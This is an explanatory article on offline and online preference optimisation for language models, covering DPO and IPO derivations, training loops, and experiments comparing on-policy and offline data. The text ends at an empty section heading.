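# Online and offline preference optimisation for language models, and how the training signal shapes the reasoning they explore

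## How preference optimisation works, offline and online

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements that one response is better than another. Developers use it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, to make the model more helpful, less harmful or better at a particular task. Comparisons are useful because people can often tell which of two summaries is better even when they would struggle to write a good one themselves.

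Preference optimisation methods are either offline or online, depending on where the judged responses come from. Offline methods learn from a fixed set of judged responses collected before training. In online methods, the model produces new responses as it trains, and a person or another model judges them. Online training costs more and often scores higher, though *CroCo* (2026) found that offline training scored higher in a comparison on Danish-language tasks. The choice also affects what reasoning a model can learn, since training can only reinforce reasoning that appears in the judged responses.

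In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to do without the separate scoring model. Their method, DPO, needed little enough compute that it spread quickly. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models among those that used DPO or a variant. Both methods start from the same objective, and DPO is easiest to understand as a rearrangement of it.

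### The policy and the reference model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores. The system's "policy" is whatever picks its next action in a given situation. For language models, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the full sequence of actions. The policy is therefore the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

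Multiplying many small probabilities is numerically awkward, so training code adds their logarithms instead. It can compute the log-probability of an existing response by running the model over the text once and adding up the token log-probabilities. Generating a new response takes a separate step for every token, which accounts for much of the difference in compute between offline and online training.

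Before preference optimisation, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in a set of good example responses. They then continue training one copy of the fine-tuned model, called the policy, and keep a second copy frozen as the reference model, π_ref. Training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

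A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. By convention, y_w is the winner and y_l is the loser. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a person picks the better one. Other sources of responses and labels are common. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) lists responses and rankings from other language models, and vote counts on public forums such as Reddit.

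A label records which response won and leaves out by how much. To get from wins to numbers, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

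If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

The assumption is strong. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce those preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the assumption unreasonable for data pooled across raters. They still adopt it for most of the paper, and most of the field adopts it too.

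A reward model is a neural network that learns to estimate r from preference pairs. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number. Training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over the pairs, which is ordinary logistic regression: the network learns to classify which response won. Afterwards it can score any response, including ones that nobody has labelled. How far to trust such a score is another matter, since the network has only ever learned from the kinds of response in its training pairs.

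### The objective and its optimum

Training a policy to earn the highest possible reward, and nothing else, goes badly. The policy drifts towards whatever odd text the reward model overrates, and it may end up giving one high-scoring response again and again. Rafailov and colleagues cite both dangers as the reason for a penalty on distance from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), defined for a given prompt as

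KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over responses y drawn from π

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each and the policy moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Because the average is taken over the policy's own responses, the divergence penalises the policy heavily for favouring text that is very improbable under the reference model, and much less for abandoning text that is common there.

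The full objective is to choose the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task.

This problem has an exact solution, and four steps lead to it.

1. Put the definition of KL divergence into the objective. The task becomes to maximise the average, over responses drawn from π, of r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].
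2. Divide by −β, which turns maximising into minimising. The quantity to average is now log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − r(x, y)/β.
3. Move the reward inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). The products no longer sum to 1 over all responses, so divide by their total, Z(x), to make a proper distribution. Call it π_opt. The quantity from step 2 is then log[ π(y | x) / π_opt(y | x) ] − log Z(x).
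4. The average of the first term is the KL divergence between π and π_opt, which has its minimum, zero, when the two are the same. The second term does not depend on π at all.

So the best policy is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale.

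When β is small, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.2, then at β = 0.1 the better one becomes about 7.4 times (exp(2)) as likely as the other. If there are no other candidates, it gets 88% of the probability, compared with 55% at β = 1.

Rare responses can also become more likely. At β = 0.1, a response that is a million times less likely than its rival under the reference model becomes equally likely once its reward is 1.38 higher. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that difference means people would prefer it about four times in five. But a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. These results describe the ideal solution. A training run that never samples or judges the rare response provides no evidence that its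 reward is high.

We also can't compute the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. RLHF avoids computing this sum by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, and adjusting the policy.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the same formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

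Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, and that reward is β times the log-ratio between policy and reference model, give or take a term that depends only on the prompt. Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. The sum that nobody could compute has gone:

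P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log[ π_opt(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π_opt(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The last step replaces the unknown π_opt with the policy in training and adjusts that policy until the observed labels are as probable as possible. Writing h for the gap between the two log-ratios,

h = log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

the DPO loss for one pair is

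−log σ( β h )

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by a log-ratio. The policy also serves as its own reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

With β = 0.1, a seemingly large change in the policy can reduce the loss only modestly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios for a pair of responses are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other. The policy now gives the preferred response about 2.7 times its reference probability and the other a little over a third of its reference probability. The gap h is 2, so the scaled margin is βh = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, σ(0.2) is about 0.550, and the loss is about 0.598.

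To reach an implied preference of 90% for the same pair, h has to rise to about 22, which means the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of roughly 3.5 billion. If each response is 100 tokens long, this requires the probability of an average token to change by only about 12%.

Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Its weight is β × σ(−βh), which is 0.05 at the start of training, 0.045 for the pair above, and more than 0.05 for a pair that the policy orders wrongly. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

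The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −3 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one give the same loss as +1 and −1. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the preferred response less probable than it was before training, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert reports that this happens in practice. The lost probability must move to other responses, possibly ones that appear in no preference pair, and he notes that the exact impact is not well known.

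The DPO loss also never reaches a floor: a wider gap always lowers it a little more. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) changes that by giving every pair the same finite target. Its loss, for the same h, is

( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair above, with h = 2, has a loss of 9. Overshooting the target is penalised as much as falling short of it. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO was motivated by the concern that DPO may learn policies that are too loosely constrained and end up always giving the same response. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use IPO for their main comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They print the target as β/2 but also write that a larger β means stronger regularisation, which fits 1/(2β), so β/2 is probably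 a slip.

### Three training loops

Neither loss depends on the source of the two responses or when they were written, so developers can choose how to supply the pairs. They mostly use one of three arrangements.

Offline DPO is the original.

1. Collect prompts with two responses each and have someone label the better response, or download a dataset in which this work is already done.
2. Run the reference model over all the responses once and store the log-probabilities.
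3. Take a batch of pairs, run the policy over them, compute the loss and update the policy.
4. Repeat step 3 until the training budget runs out.

Ideally the reference model wrote the responses, but often another model did. Rafailov and colleagues trained on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic in which the response pairs came from a large model they could not identify. In such cases they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, so that its responses at least resemble those in the data. People usually judge the responses, though a language model can also label a fixed dataset. Because the data never change, a developer pays for the labels once and can reuse them to train with different values of β. Training takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning plus one extra pass by the reference model. According to Lambert, storing that model's log-probabilities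 in advance, as in step 2, halves the peak memory.

Iterative DPO works in rounds.

1. Sample two or more responses to each of a large set of prompts from the current policy.
2. Have a judge score or compare them, and keep a better and a worse response for each prompt.
3. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss, just as in the offline case.
4. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

Here the policy produces the responses, and the data change once per round. The judge is commonly a reward model, but it can also be the policy itself, prompted to grade its own work. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes this approach, known as self-rewarding. It removes the need for an outside judge but makes the quality of the labels depend on the model being trained. Working in rounds adds a bulk job of generating and judging responses between them, which a developer can run separately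 from training and check before continuing.

Fully online DPO shrinks the round to a single update.

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample two responses to each from the policy as it stands.
3. Have a judge pick the better one.
4. Compute the loss and update the policy once.
5. Throw the pairs away and return to step 1.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a large language model, Google's PaLM 2-L, to judge the responses of a much smaller one. Such judges tend to favour a response because of where it appears in the pair, so the researchers had the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. Its choices matched human labels 73% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 70% on harmlessness. A variant in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) samples several responses to a prompt,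 scores them with a reward model and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

People can hardly judge samples at this pace. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 updates, which took about 256,000 samples. *D2PO* (2024) describes a compromise in which people label some of the new samples and a model, kept up to date on those labels, judges the rest.

Generation is the other large use of time and compute. Each update must wait for the policy to generate responses and the judge to evaluate them, and running the judge requires additional compute.

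The choice of judge matters as much as the pace. A reward model is quick, but it has usually been trained on an earlier model's responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. A language-model judge takes more compute per verdict but needs no such training, and a developer can change what it rewards by rewriting its instructions. When Guo and colleagues instructed their judge to favour helpful, very short responses, the policy's average response shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human ratings of quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 on a five-point scale, which was still slightly above the starting model's rating.

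### Same loss, different data

All three loops can use exactly the same loss. Tang and colleagues compared offline and online runs that used the same IPO loss and set of hyperparameters but differed in where the responses came from.

The fully online loop differs because the policy being trained writes the responses, so a change in its parameters affects the loss in two ways. It changes the probabilities in the formula and also which responses are sampled. Guo and colleagues ignore the second effect. Their code treats each new pair as fixed data, so a single online update is the same calculation as an offline one.

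Swamy and colleagues showed that fitting a policy directly to a set of preference pairs can produce the same policy as training a reward model on those pairs and then optimising a policy against it online. They proved this for the case where the optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. They also point out that sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer, since all of that information comes from the labelled pairs. Any advantage of online training in this setting must therefore come from practice falling short of the theoretical ideal. An outside judge such as PaLM 2-L is different because its verdicts add information that the original pairs lacked.

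Training is online if new responses and judgements keep arriving while it runs, and an update is on-policy if its responses come from the current policy. Guo and colleagues separate the two terms in an appendix, though papers often use them interchangeably. An online run that mixes fresh pairs with old ones is partly off-policy. If the starting model wrote the responses in an offline dataset, they are on-policy for the first update and off-policy from the second, because the policy has changed.

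Sampled responses become more stale with each update to the policy. If a developer samples a large batch and takes twenty updates on it before sampling again, the twentieth update uses responses from the policy as it was nineteen updates earlier. Iterative DPO does this by design, with far more updates per round. In practice, definitions allow some staleness. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) defines the online setting as one where preferences come from "the current (or a recent) policy", and samples a few updates old are still commonly called on-policy as long as the policy has barely changed.

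Responses from a different model are much further from what the policy would write. Guo and colleagues took summaries by GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller model, and by PaLM 2-S, and computed how probable each was under GPT-2 Large. The PaLM 2-S summaries were clearly less probable than GPT-2 Large's own, even those that had lost their comparisons. Offline training on another model's responses therefore updates the policy on text it would seldom write.

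### Methods that use scores instead of pairs

Two other online methods are often discussed alongside DPO. Both use a numerical score for each response and don't need preference pairs while training the policy.

RLHF traditionally uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, subtracts the KL penalty, and raises the probability of responses that did better than expected, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. The expectation comes from an additional network, the value model, which developers have to train and hold in memory alongside the other models.

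Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and uses the group's average as the expected score. Training then makes a response more probable if it scores above that average. If every response in the group gets the same score, the comparison gives no signal.

Online DPO falls between the two families. Like them, it requires a judge, but it does not require a value model. It also uses less of the judge's output. If the judge scores eight responses, the best-against-worst variant uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, whereas GRPO uses all eight scores.

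### The reasoning trace and the response

So far, "response" has meant everything the model writes after the prompt. Many current models first write out their working, called the reasoning trace, which is sometimes very long, and then give an answer, called the final response. For an algebra problem, the trace might contain three failed attempts, a check by substitution and a change of method, while the final response is two lines long.

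People, reward models and automatic checks against a known answer usually assess only the response. When the judge is itself a reasoning model, its reasoning can also be withheld. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the expert judge, Claude Opus 4.5, could use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning before giving its verdict, but the researchers left that reasoning out of the written feedback they passed to a smaller reward model.

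The formulas above need some care once a trace is present. Write z for the trace and y for the response. The policy produces them in order, so their joint probability is

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Computing the probability of the response alone would require summing over every trace that could have led to it, which is as intractable as computing Z(x). Training code therefore usually treats the trace and response as one sequence and uses the log-probability of the whole, although the label or score may depend only on y. When the response wins its comparison, the update raises the probability of the entire sequence, including the three failed attempts.

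## Experiments comparing offline and online training

A fair comparison of offline and online training must control for several differences. An online run usually uses more compute, relies on a judge that the offline run doesn't have, and may use a different loss, and any of these could explain a higher score. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind controlled for the loss and the information about preferences, but not for compute. Their models are small by today's standards, and their scores date from 2024. However, the team also tested five explanations for the gap they found between offline and online training, and those tests still help in interpreting newer results.

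### A controlled comparison

The researchers started with four public sets of preference pairs: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and on harmlessness, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Asking people to judge every policy would have been impractical, so they built a substitute judge for each dataset.

1. Train a judge with 11 billion parameters on the original labels. The researchers call it the golden preference model, and its verdicts count as the truth from here on.
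2. Have the golden judge relabel all the training pairs.
3. For the offline run, train a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For the online run, train a second judge, also with 770 million parameters, on the same relabelled pairs. Then train the policy on pairs of its own samples, with this smaller judge picking each winner.
5. Compare every policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy, and count how often the golden judge prefers them.

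Unlike a reward model, both judges read two responses together and predict which is better.

The two runs began from the same fine-tuned model and minimised the same IPO loss. The online policy had no access to the golden judge, only to the smaller judge, which was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner has the advantage of receiving the true reward. The online policy lacked that advantage, so it was unclear whether sampling would help.

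The researchers plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model, so that they could compare policies that had moved equally far from it. This comparison leaves out compute, where offline training has its clearest advantage. The tuning, however, favoured offline training. The online run used one fixed configuration of 4,000 updates, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task. The team pooled the offline results from several learning rates, several values of β and runs of up to 20,000 updates.

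In both offline and online training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin for summaries and helpfulness and a narrower margin for the other two.

### Five explanations for the gap

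One possible explanation was coverage. An online run of 4,000 updates with batches of 32 trains on about 128,000 pairs, written by a policy that keeps changing, and a fixed dataset may contain less variety. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them as an offline dataset. Training in the original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model gets the same data in the same sequence. Losing even one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically.

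The researchers then shuffled the saved pairs from the online run and trained a new policy on them. It had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy, but did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where training on shuffled data came much closer to the online result. Variety in the data therefore could not explain the gap alone. The order seemed to matter too, perhaps because online training uses each response when the policy is likely to write it. After shuffling, the first update may use a response that the online policy wrote thousands of updates later.

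Another possible explanation is that the offline responses were not good enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, sampled both responses of each pair from it and had the golden judge label them. A new policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, even after 20,000 updates. Theory predicts that the trained policy should improve on the policy that generated the data, but it ended up far worse. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that the policy behind the data gives every possible response some chance of appearing. A real policy's samples cover only a small part of the possible responses.

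The third explanation was that online policies might benefit from labels given by judges that are better at telling good responses from bad. A policy trained with IPO, like one trained with DPO, can also act as a judge. Offline policies reached only about 70% accuracy on their training pairs, while the separate judges reached 70–90%.

The separate judges were more accurate, but how accurately a policy classified pairs did not predict the quality of its responses. Among offline policies, there was little correlation between the two. Online policies wrote better responses but classified fewer than half of the original pairs correctly. No policy ranked its own samples significantly better than chance.

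Part of the reason is how offline training lowers its loss. In all the runs, the preferred responses in the original dataset became less probable during training, and their probability fell most steeply offline. As long as the probability of the rejected responses fell further, the policy still became a better classifier, but it didn't write more responses like the preferred ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline training improves a policy's writing much less directly than online training does.

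So the problem might have been the loss and not the data. The researchers repeated the comparison with a loss that raises the probability of the better response in each pair and ignores the worse one. Online training still did better except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did about as well. But with this loss, training on the shuffled copy of the online data worked about as well as the online run. Coverage, which had explained little under IPO, now explained most of the difference. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of the worse response.

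Finally, making the policy larger might be enough to close the gap. The team trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters and kept the smaller judge unchanged. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training as the policy grew. The gap for ordinary offline data also shrank, but more slowly, and the results don't show whether it would eventually close. If the trend continued beyond 11 billion parameters, coverage would account for more of the gap in today's largest models than it did in the main experiment.

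A last set of runs looked for offline data that did help. The researchers varied which policies wrote the two responses.

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to what the starting model would write | Hard to beat |
| Starting model and online policy after 800 updates | About as good; the better choice varied by dataset |
| Online policy after 800 updates and after 4,000 | Clearly worse |
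| Online policy after 4,000 updates, both responses | Little gain over the starting model |

Including at least one response from the starting model helped, but a large difference in quality between the two responses did not help if both were far from what the policy would write at the start. The team had deliberately brought the starting model close to the original dataset by first fine-tuning it on both the winning and the losing responses. Offline training on such data resembles the early part of an online run.

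Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they used open datasets, a simulated judge and models well short of the state of the art. They also say that harder reward-modelling tasks could change the comparison. They tested policies on prompts from the training set, so their results don't show how well either method generalises to new prompts. People might not have agreed with the measured win rates, because the policies, the judge that trained them and the judge that scored them all came from the T5 model family.

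### How fresh the samples need to be

Training would take much less compute if a policy could learn from slightly old samples instead of new ones at every update, and the shuffling experiment suggests that it can. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved online data slightly, the policy performed about as well as it had online. With more shuffling, performance held for a while and then dropped significantly. Each pair could evidently come from a slightly different version of the policy, as long as most of the data still resembled what the current policy would write.

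*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online DPO, which controls how often the model generating the responses is updated. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains, and the generating copy receives the trained parameters every s updates. At s = 1 the training is fully online. If s exceeds the number of updates in the run, the generating copy never changes and the policy trains offline on the starting model's samples. Intermediate values can refresh the samples far more often than iterative DPO does. DPO's loss allows training on older samples, but the standard form of GRPO requires samples from the current policy, and the effect of training it on older ones was still poorly understood in mid-2025.

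Further evidence comes from methods that use a batch of samples more than once. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that PPO tolerated this reuse better than REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that makes one update per sample. PPO filters out responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. The researchers describe a trade-off between drawing more samples and making more updates on each batch, and the better choice depends on which is a developer's bottleneck.

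### When on-policy data helps

Online training can't help much if the model already often writes the best responses. Tajwar and colleagues focused on this in experiments ranging from toy problems with a handful of possible responses to language models trained on public preference data. They sorted methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they actively lower the probability of bad responses. Methods that did either generally outperformed those that only imitated good responses, and combining the two brought further gains.

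The benefit of on-policy sampling depended on how often the model already produced good responses. Suppose raters prefer very short answers and the model nearly always writes long ones. A fixed dataset drawn from the model then contains few short answers, but a policy that samples as it learns can shift towards them step by step. If the model already writes short answers most of the time, supervised training on the preferred ones may be enough. Tajwar and colleagues recommend on-policy sampling in the first case and say it may not be necessary in the second.

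Xu and colleagues compared DPO with a carefully implemented PPO in the 2024 paper *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. Tang and colleagues list this paper among the studies that found on-policy sampling important. The comparison is weaker evidence about where responses should come from, because PPO and DPO also differ in their loss and in whether they use a reward model.

The most direct challenge to this consensus came a year later, in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the preference pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, or from the model's own samples. One preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of data, so the labelling standard was the same. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with a reference set.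 They are corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Training data, round by round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then own samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own samples, then dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
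| Own samples, then own samples | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own samples as from training on the dataset. A second round on fresh samples added another 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 for a round on the dataset. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own samples as from the dataset. After one round on the dataset, though, it gained much more from its own samples, which raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3. Phi-2 barely improved under any schedule, and training on its own samples first made it worse.

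Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, the model hasn't yet learned what the judge prefers and needs varied examples, which it can't produce itself. In the second, it writes reasonably good responses and learns more from high-quality ones. To separate the effect of the data's quality from that of its source, they also trained Zephyr on responses by Llama-3, which were better than those in the dataset but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses improved Zephyr by 5.4 points, no more than Zephyr's own samples did. After a first round on the dataset, a second round on Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 for more of the dataset.

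The last result fits the findings of Tang and colleagues fairly well, since Zephyr learned more from its own responses than from Llama-3's, even though Llama-3 did better on this test than Zephyr did at that point. The first round fits them less well. Zephyr more than doubled its score by training on other models' text, whereas good responses from a distant policy hardly helped in the DeepMind experiments. The difference in variety could explain this, but the two studies also differ in models, losses and measures, and neither tested the other's set-up.

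Sun and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing the training data. For each prompt, the preference model compares the policy's own two samples with the two responses in the dataset. If the policy's samples win more than half of these comparisons, it should train on them; otherwise it should use the dataset. Before training, Llama-3's samples won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and the rule gave the better choice for all three models. After a first round of training on the dataset, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and its own samples became the better choice.

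The rule failed once, when Zephyr had trained for a round on its own samples and won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from the dataset. Apart from that case, the "stage" is in practice a check on whether the model's own responses are better than the available alternatives. The check takes little compute and doesn't require accepting the theory behind it.

Further tests partly supported this account. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained more from the dataset than from its own samples in every round, as the rule predicted. Pythia-6.9B also did better with the dataset, but in the first round both kinds of data made it worse. Training with a different loss, SLiC-HF, gave a broadly similar pattern, except that Llama-3's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it trained on its own samples after a round on the dataset.

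All of these models date from before 2025, and the smaller ones wrote poor responses to begin with. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had also been through preference training before the experiment, which may have prepared it to learn from its own responses. Capable instruction-tuned models available to developers today are probably more like Llama-3-8B-Instruct than Phi-2. But the models in the experiment differ in size, earlier training and model family all at once, so the results can't show which of these made the difference.

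### Two recent cases for offline training

Offline training performed better in two 2026 studies, which used newer models, than in earlier experiments. In both studies, the "offline" pairs came from the model's own samples.

*CroCo* studied preference training across European languages. EuroLLM-9B generated 64 responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, then trained with DPO for one pass. For the online comparison, they adapted Guo and colleagues' method. The policy generated 16 responses per prompt during training, and the same reward model scored them.

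The starting model averaged 65.0 on seven Danish tasks. Offline training raised that average by about 0.6 points by step 200, and the gain lasted. Online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting average and fluctuated more. The researchers' explanation is that online training lets a policy exploit the errors of an outside reward model, while offline training uses that model only once, on responses generated before the policy changed.

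This may well have happened, but the experiment didn't measure it. The online policies in the DeepMind study also learned from a separate judge and still did better than the offline ones. One difference is that their judge was trained on responses close to the policy's own, whereas the reward model in *CroCo* was trained on English preference data and used to score Danish. The online run in *CroCo* also had a quarter as many responses to choose from per prompt. *CroCo* tests one online method in one language and calls the result suggestive.

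The paper also reports training EuroLLM-9B on responses from aya-3B, a smaller model. With training on all the languages together, EuroLLM's own samples gave better results in five of the seven languages, all but Danish and Italian. The paper attributes the overall difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But the reward model also scored aya-3B's responses lower on average, so quality could explain the difference too. Responses from a stronger outside model would have tested the paper's explanation better.

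The second study concerns research agents, language models that answer hard questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent without online reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions by proprietary models. The fine-tuned agent then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO.

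The DPO stage raised OffSeeker's scores on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. OffSeeker scored higher than WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that had online training, on three benchmarks and lower on three. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, OffSeeker scored 26.6 to WebExplorer-8B's 31.8 in the Chinese version and 12.8 to 14.6 in the English version. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, OffSeeker scored 51.5 to WebExplorer-8B's 47.6. The two agents also had different fine-tuning data, so the differences in score can't be attributed entirely to whether training was online or offline.

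A more useful comparison is how much each agent gained from its second stage of training. Zhou and colleagues list scores before and after that stage for two agents that used online reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Second stage | GAIA | BrowseComp (Chinese) | BrowseComp (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | Offline DPO | 47.6 → 51.5 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 |
| DeepDive-9B | Online | not given | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 |
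| WebSailor-v2-30B | Online | 66.0 → 74.1 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 |

DeepDive gained almost nothing from online training, so online training doesn't guarantee progress. WebSailor-v2, a larger and already stronger model, gained far more than OffSeeker did. OffSeeker's results support the claim in its subtitle that online reinforcement learning is "not all you need" for a good research agent. But the main results include no online-trained version of the same model, so they don't rule out that online training would have helped.

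The better argument for the offline approach is that online training is expensive and slow. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on a similar 8-billion-parameter agent for 50 updates. The web searches cost about $350, and the run took roughly a day, at 20 to 30 minutes per update. They estimate that the searches cost more than $2,900 for WebExplorer's training and more than $4,300 for DeepDive's.

The paper gives OffSeeker's search cost as zero, which seems to leave out the cost of collecting its data. On a sample of its questions, a session took an average of 11.2 tool calls. At that rate, the 33,000 sessions would have needed about 370,000 calls, which would cost around $370 if all were searches at the paper's price of $1 per thousand. Discarded sessions and the attempts behind the preference pairs would add to that. Still, a developer pays this cost only once, and the researchers have released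 the data.

### What published recipes use

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 often use both kinds of training, one after the other. Zhou and colleagues compare OffSeeker with eight other systems, most of them research agents. Six combine an offline stage with an online one: the general-purpose model Kimi K2 and the agents WebDancer, WebSailor, WebExplorer, Tongyi DeepResearch and DeepDive. ASearcher used only online training, and WebShaper only offline. The offline stage may be supervised fine-tuning on good examples, as it was for DeepDive, instead of preference optimisation.

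The online stage usually uses reinforcement learning on scores, as in GRPO, rather than online DPO. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, most open-source implementations of GRPO generate new samples for every update.

Developers who use DPO tend to have the model generate its own preference pairs, in one round or several. *CroCo* and OffSeeker each used a single round. Some of the iterative recipes that Sun and colleagues reviewed start with the model's own samples, while others first train on pairs from elsewhere. Their results for Zephyr and Llama-3 suggest that training on outside pairs first helps when the model's own responses are still weak.

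## Why fresh samples can help, and when the reward model undoes the gain

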